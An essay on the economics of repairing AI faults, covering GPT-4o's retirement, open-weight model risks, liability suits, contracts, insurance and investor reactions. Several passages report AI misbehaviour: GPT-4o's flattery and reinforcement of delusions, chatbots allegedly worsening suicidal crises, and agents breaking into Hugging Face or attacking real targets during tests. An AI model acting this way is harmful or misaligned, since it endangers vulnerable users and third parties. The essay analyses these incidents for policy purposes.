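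In ordinary software, a published fix can help attackers if they study it before customers receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The model used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. This risk makes it more dangerous to sell a product first and fix it later. The developer of a hosted model can avoid it by installing a correction before announcing it.

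Competition may affect how quickly companies fix faults. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, measured how long vendors took to patch software flaws that they shared with other vendors. They found evidence that patching times were influenced both by direct competitors and by vendors in other markets whose products had the same flaw. AI developers could face similar pressure, since different models often make the same mistakes. A developer would look slow if customers could see that a rival had already corrected a shared fault.

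### How users brought GPT-4o back

A developer that can withdraw a model in a day may keep it available to avoid losing customers who like it. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users did not regain access.

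OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model. They also preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

VentureBeat reports that a critic named Terre argued GPT-4o's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to preserve the model as evidence of the problem, because he thought it pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. That may be true of some users, but people might also fight to keep a model that helped them, so the campaign alone can't settle the question.

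OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did or plans to do |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed the model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users |
| February 13, 2026 | Removed it from ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| April 3, 2026 | Removed it from business customers' custom chatbots |
| October 23, 2026 | Shut down the first dated version in the API |
| January 14, 2027 | Plans to shut down the other dated text versions in the API |

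The whole process will have taken about 17 months. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for the last API versions, half the usual minimum, and did not explain why.

When OpenAI announced the February removal, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because free users had lost access months earlier. Subscribers again threatened to cancel, but this time the removal went ahead. Demand for GPT-4o had by then delayed its retirement and led OpenAI to give newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm.

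OpenAI retired GPT-4o as an old product and did not mention safety as a reason. The episode shows that paying customers can delay a retirement, but not that they could stop an urgent safety recall. When OpenAI treated the model's flattery as a fault in April 2025, it acted within days.

Some supporters of GPT-4o still want it back. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that on October 7 a user called BlueBeba made a new proposal asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights but keep its training data and methods private. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but too valuable ever to release. If OpenAI agreed, supporters could run the model for as long as they liked, and nobody could withdraw it again.

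### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

The open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't be recalled. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. It was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, either by retraining it to stop refusing requests or by running it without the filters that a hosted service would apply. The developer can't see what users do with their copies and can't ban them. Transformer describes removing the safeguards as trivial and says that current techniques do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

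Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3.2 in December 2025, the documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them. He also thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be truly dangerous, and noted that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models.

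He was concerned that some later model will cross a dangerous threshold, and a developer needs to discover this before releasing the weights. DeepSeek's failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is only weak evidence about any tests the company ran privately.

The danger depends partly on how far open models trail the most capable hosted ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

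These lags suggest how much time a developer gains by restricting access to a dangerous ability. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking features in September 2026. If the best open models remain six to seven months behind, people could download a model with similar abilities around March or April 2027, though open models may progress faster or slower. The people who defend computer systems might have only until then to prepare.

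### When an open model is easier to repair

Defenders of open models can point out that a deployer with its own copy can inspect the model, retrain it and install the correction the same day, without waiting for the developer. Outside researchers can also inspect and retrain the model and publish the result. No company can cut off access to the deployer's copy or replace it with a version that breaks the deployer's product. The customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have kept working if they had been running a downloaded model on their own computers.

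Openness can shorten or prolong a fault, depending on who runs the copies. Suppose a hosted model and an open one each cause 50 wrong doses a day. The hosted model's developer repairs it for everyone after ten days, by which time it has caused 500 wrong doses. Skilled deployers, who account for 80% of the open model's use, repair their copies after three days, but the other deployers never repair theirs.

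After ten days, the open model has caused 220 wrong doses. Its total stays below the other model's until day 38, when both stand at 500. By the end of a year, the open model has caused 3,770, almost all of them through the copies that nobody repaired.

Many open models are also the basis for others. When a hospital software company retrains an open model on medical records, it creates a new set of weights. If the original developer later publishes a corrected version, the company must repeat its training and testing on that version or find another way to repair its model. A small company might reasonably put this off if its product seems to work, and it may not know that the base model has a fault.

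## Do the costs of a failure return to the companies that could have prevented it?

A company saves money by delaying repairs to its copy of a model as long as someone else pays for the fault. Lawsuits, contracts, insurance premiums and lost business can each shift part of the cost back to the company, and how much it has to pay affects how hard it tries to prevent the next failure.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A company will buy it only if the company bears more than 20% of that harm, because otherwise the safeguard costs at least as much as it saves the company. A company that bears 10% would save $500,000, while one that bears 30% would save $1.5 million.

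The share can easily be lower than that. If one victim in four realises that a model caused her loss and sues, half of those who sue win, and courts award the full loss, the company pays for 12.5% of the harm. In principle, courts could correct this by awarding winners eight times their loss. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have justified punitive damages in this way. Legal fees and lost customers add to the company's costs.

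### What accident law can and can't do

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) compares two main rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If courts work perfectly, both rules lead the company to buy the $1 million safeguard.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the amount of business a company does. Suppose a carefully built model still causes $2 of harm for every thousand medical questions, and the developer earns $1 from answering them. Under strict liability, the developer would stop answering medical questions. Under negligence, it would continue, because a careful company owes nothing for the harm that remains. Negligence can reduce the number of harmful events by making a fault rarer, but it gives a careful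 developer no reason to limit how often the model is used.

With two companies in the supply chain, it also matters which one pays for the harm. Suppose either company could prevent the $5 million of harm on its own, at a cost of $1 million for the developer or $3 million for the deployer, and they can't make a deal with each other.

| Developer bears | Deployer bears | Victims bear | What happens |
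|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | The developer prevents the harm for $1 million |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | The developer prevents the harm for $1 million |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | The deployer prevents the harm for $3 million |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | Nobody prevents the harm |

A court could avoid the last two results by making the developer pay for everything, but it would need to know what prevention costs each company. The companies could also avoid the $3 million safeguard themselves if the deployer paid the developer to do the work. In Tsoy's model, moving accident costs from deployers to the developer changes nothing because the companies can bargain freely in this way. Moving costs from victims to either company does have an effect, because it increases the total cost that the two companies have a reason to avoid.

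A company can't pay more than it owns, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a small company's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguard prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. But if the company has only $50 million to lose, the safeguard saves it $500,000 a year on average. Only a company with more than $200 million at stake would buy it.

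The small company wouldn't choose to insure against the full damage either, since that would cost at least $10 million a year. If the law required insurance and the insurer could check for the safeguard, the company could save about $10 million in premiums by spending $2 million on it. This is one argument for the kind of insurance mandate that Trout favours. The argument fails if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, because the premium would then be the same with or without it.

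The leading developers have much more to lose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi puts Anthropic's money on hand before its share offering at $131 billion, enough to pay for many lawsuits. But he puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the victims of an enormous accident might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the money.

### What the courts have decided

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. When he sued, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make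 its chatbot accurate.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. If 1,000 passengers had each lost that much through the same wrong answer, and ten of them had gone to the tribunal, Air Canada would have paid for 1% of the harm. The ruling shows that a deployer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot, but small losses rarely justify the effort of a claim. The ruling didn't require the chatbot's supplier to pay anything, because Moffatt sued only the airline.

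The claims against developers involve much greater losses. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design.

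The case ended before a jury could consider those claims. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reports, but the terms were not immediately available. The settlements may have cost the companies a lot of money, but they produced no ruling from which other developers could learn how much care is enough.

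*Raine v. OpenAI* is still undecided. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

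The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI used technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The alleged difference fits the theory of deterrence, because copyright owners often have lawyers and can prove their losses, so a developer has good reason to expect to pay them damages. OpenAI may have had other reasons, though, because cutting off someone in distress could also do harm.

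A California court has since grouped the Raines' case with others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o.

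When many people blame the same model, suing costs each of them less. If it costs $3.3 million to get expert evidence about how GPT-4o was trained, a single family probably can't afford it, but 33 families could split the cost at $100,000 each. Harm is therefore easier to trace to a developer in a market with a few widely used models than in one with hundreds of obscure models.

The families say that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are product defects. Their strict liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which strict liability wouldn't apply. If a court agreed, the families could still claim negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

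Some plaintiffs were never users. In one of the California state court suits, the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself says that ChatGPT made his mental health crisis worse. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the same two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding whether related state cases made the federal suit unnecessary, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

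OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families and survivors amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked for dismissal in November. These cases matter for deterrence because customers put little pressure on a developer to protect strangers. If strangers can't sue successfully, the developer may bear almost none of the harm.

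Governments can sue even when victims don't. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

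### What changes in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

A victim must still show that a product was defective and caused her harm, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, they can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. This should make companies pay for a larger share of the harm their products cause, because a parent who receives a wrong dose from a chatbot has no access to its test results.

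Under the directive, the maker of a faulty component can also be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A firm that substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's liability. No contract can remove the victim's rights, although the companies can still argue about who finally pays.

The new rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's airfare. They also exempt free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so people harmed by some open-weight models may be able to sue only the deployer. And a company can generally defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. Developers may try that defence for very rare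 faults, and courts will have to decide whether it applies to faults that longer testing could have found.

### How contracts move the bill

A deployer that has compensated its customers may try to recover the money from the developer, but its contract with the developer can limit how much it gets. Software contracts commonly cap liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If the pharmacy chain pays $200,000 a year for its model and a fault in the model leads to $5 million of claims, the developer would repay at most $200,000 under such a cap, or 4%.

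A developer protected by this cap wouldn't spend $1 million to prevent the fault if it had only one customer. If six similar customers would make the same claim, it could owe $1.2 million, so prevention would be worth the price. Caps therefore weaken a large developer's incentive to prevent faults less than a small one's, if a fault affects many customers and they all claim.

There are good reasons for a cap on liability. A developer that earns $200,000 from a pharmacy can't see how the pharmacy instructs the model or whether a pharmacist checks its answers. If its liability were unlimited, it might charge far more or refuse medical customers. The pharmacy would also have less reason to check the answers if it expected the developer to pay for every mistake.

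Contracts can also shift costs to the developer through an indemnity, a promise to pay for certain claims against the other party. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI both promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Microsoft's promise applies only if customers use the filters built into its products, which gives them a reason to keep the filters on. Developers could make similar promises about wrong doses, but those losses are probably harder to predict and would depend more on how each customer used the model.

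Large customers can negotiate better terms, and may demand them when a supplier looks risky. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to ask for extra contractual protections. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't work out what share of deployers' losses developers bear. The terms on a developer's website mainly show what its smaller customers have to accept.

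A liability cap agreed between two companies doesn't bind third parties, so the developer may still have to pay if one sues it directly. Anthropic tells investors that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### Why one shared model is hard to insure

An insurer that charges careless companies more can give them a reason to become careful before anyone gets hurt. Until recently, many companies had some cover for AI without buying it separately, because ordinary business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurance against hacking began the same way, but insurers then excluded hacking from ordinary policies and developed separate ones for it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* describes AI insurance as following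 the same path.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers file wording they want to be able to use, so this number doesn't measure how many companies have lost cover.

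Companies can buy new insurance policies written for AI, but some have large gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a listed model used for its stated purpose. If a pharmacy's supplier retires that model and the pharmacy moves to a newer one, the pharmacy could lose its cover until it updates the policy. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most products built on large language models. Policies also lack a standard definition of AI.

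Some of this caution comes from a lack of past claims, which insurers use to set prices. A shared model creates another problem that more data won't solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Claims average $10 million a year whether the pharmacies fail independently or all at once. But the insurer must also keep enough money available for a bad year, which costs, say, 5% of that money annually.

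| | Unrelated failures | One shared model that fails for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money to keep available | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Annual cost of keeping it available | $1 million | $50 million |
| Premium per pharmacy | $11,000 | $60,000 |

(With unrelated failures, claims would exceed $20 million in fewer than 0.2% of years.)

Few pharmacies would pay six times their average loss for insurance. The insurer could limit its total payout for failures of any one model, but then each pharmacy would recover only a small part of its loss after a widespread failure. The insurer could also cover products that run on different models, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes.

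The developer faces the same problem on a larger scale. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic says that its existing insurance may not cover all claims over misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent" and says that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning doesn't include the amount of cover Anthropic has.

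OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover. A developer that pays its own claims has a stronger reason to prevent losses it can afford than one whose insurer pays them for a fixed premium. But no insurer then charges the developer more for being careless, and its money may run out in a catastrophe.

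### What customers and investors did

Researchers often measure the cost of a scandal with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price with the change expected from the rest of the market's movement. If a share normally moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, and it falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, the expected loss is 1.2% and the unexplained loss is 2.8%.

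The method works badly for the most important AI incidents of 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Large listed companies such as Alphabet have so many other businesses that an AI failure may hardly affect their share price. When it does, investors may be reacting to something other than the harm. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. The error hurt almost nobody, and investors were probably more worried about Microsoft, which was just then challenging Google's search engine.

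OpenAI's revenue gives a rough idea of how customers reacted to the break-in. Its annual rate was over $20 billion at the end of 2025. The Business Times reported a rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. These figures are unaudited and may not measure the same thing. If they are roughly right, customers did not leave in large numbers. But OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, and its revenue might have grown faster without the break-in.

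Investigations can also burden companies with legal fees, demands on managers' time and the threat of new rules. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. Later that month, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reports that the commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the incident may not have prompted it.

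Investors could react to all of this when Anthropic sold shares in November. The company had expected a price of $70 to $78 per share but set it at $83 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial share sale. An analyst told The National that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares ended their first day up 17% at $97.17, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

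Anthropic raised money on very good terms in the sale despite the year's incidents and more than 90 pages of warnings. Investors may still have taken the risks into account, since they might have paid even more for a safer company. But they had reason to care about only part of the harm. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so an accident that costs the public ten times the company's value is no worse for them than one that only bankrupts it.

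Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business scholar at Tufts University, makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). He writes that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover those. It wouldn't make Anthropic pay for the harm its products cause, but it might help victims, regulators and insurers to do so. Chakravorti runs a register of AI risks that could supply material for these statements, so he has some stake in the idea.

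### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

An accident can reduce trust in companies that had nothing to do with it, as happened after Three Mile Island. Anthropic warns investors that the same could happen in AI. This gives careful developers a reason to worry about careless ones, but a careless developer bears only part of the losses its accidents cause.

Suppose there are five developers of equal size. An accident at one would cost the industry an expected $100 million in lost sales and new rules, and customers can't tell the developers apart, so each would lose $20 million. That developer could prevent the accident for $30 million, but this would save it only $20 million, so it does nothing, and the other four together lose an expected $80 million.

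Those four would gain if they could make the fifth buy the safeguard. They could agree on common standards, refuse to work with a company that ignores them, or ask the government to make them compulsory. But if such an effort costs $25 million, no company will pay for it alone to save $20 million. All four benefit if one acts, so each may wait for another to do it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't guarantee the rest of the industry will adopt similar safety measures, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026).

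Large developers may also support a strict common standard partly to keep out newcomers that can't afford the audits. Regulators would need to check whether a proposed rule prevents accidents or mainly protects the companies that asked for it.

The calculation changes if customers know which company was careless. Suppose that company now loses $70 million and the other four lose $7.5 million each. The careless company would buy the $30 million safeguard without pressure from its rivals. The rivals would have less reason to police it, and they might profit from its accident if enough of its customers moved to them.

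Customers can tell companies apart only if they know what went wrong. When four developers' models attacked real targets during tests run by the same contractor, the common cause took seven weeks to become public. Detailed incident reports would help assign blame correctly, but publishing them can be expensive for a developer. Anthropic warns investors that even its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".
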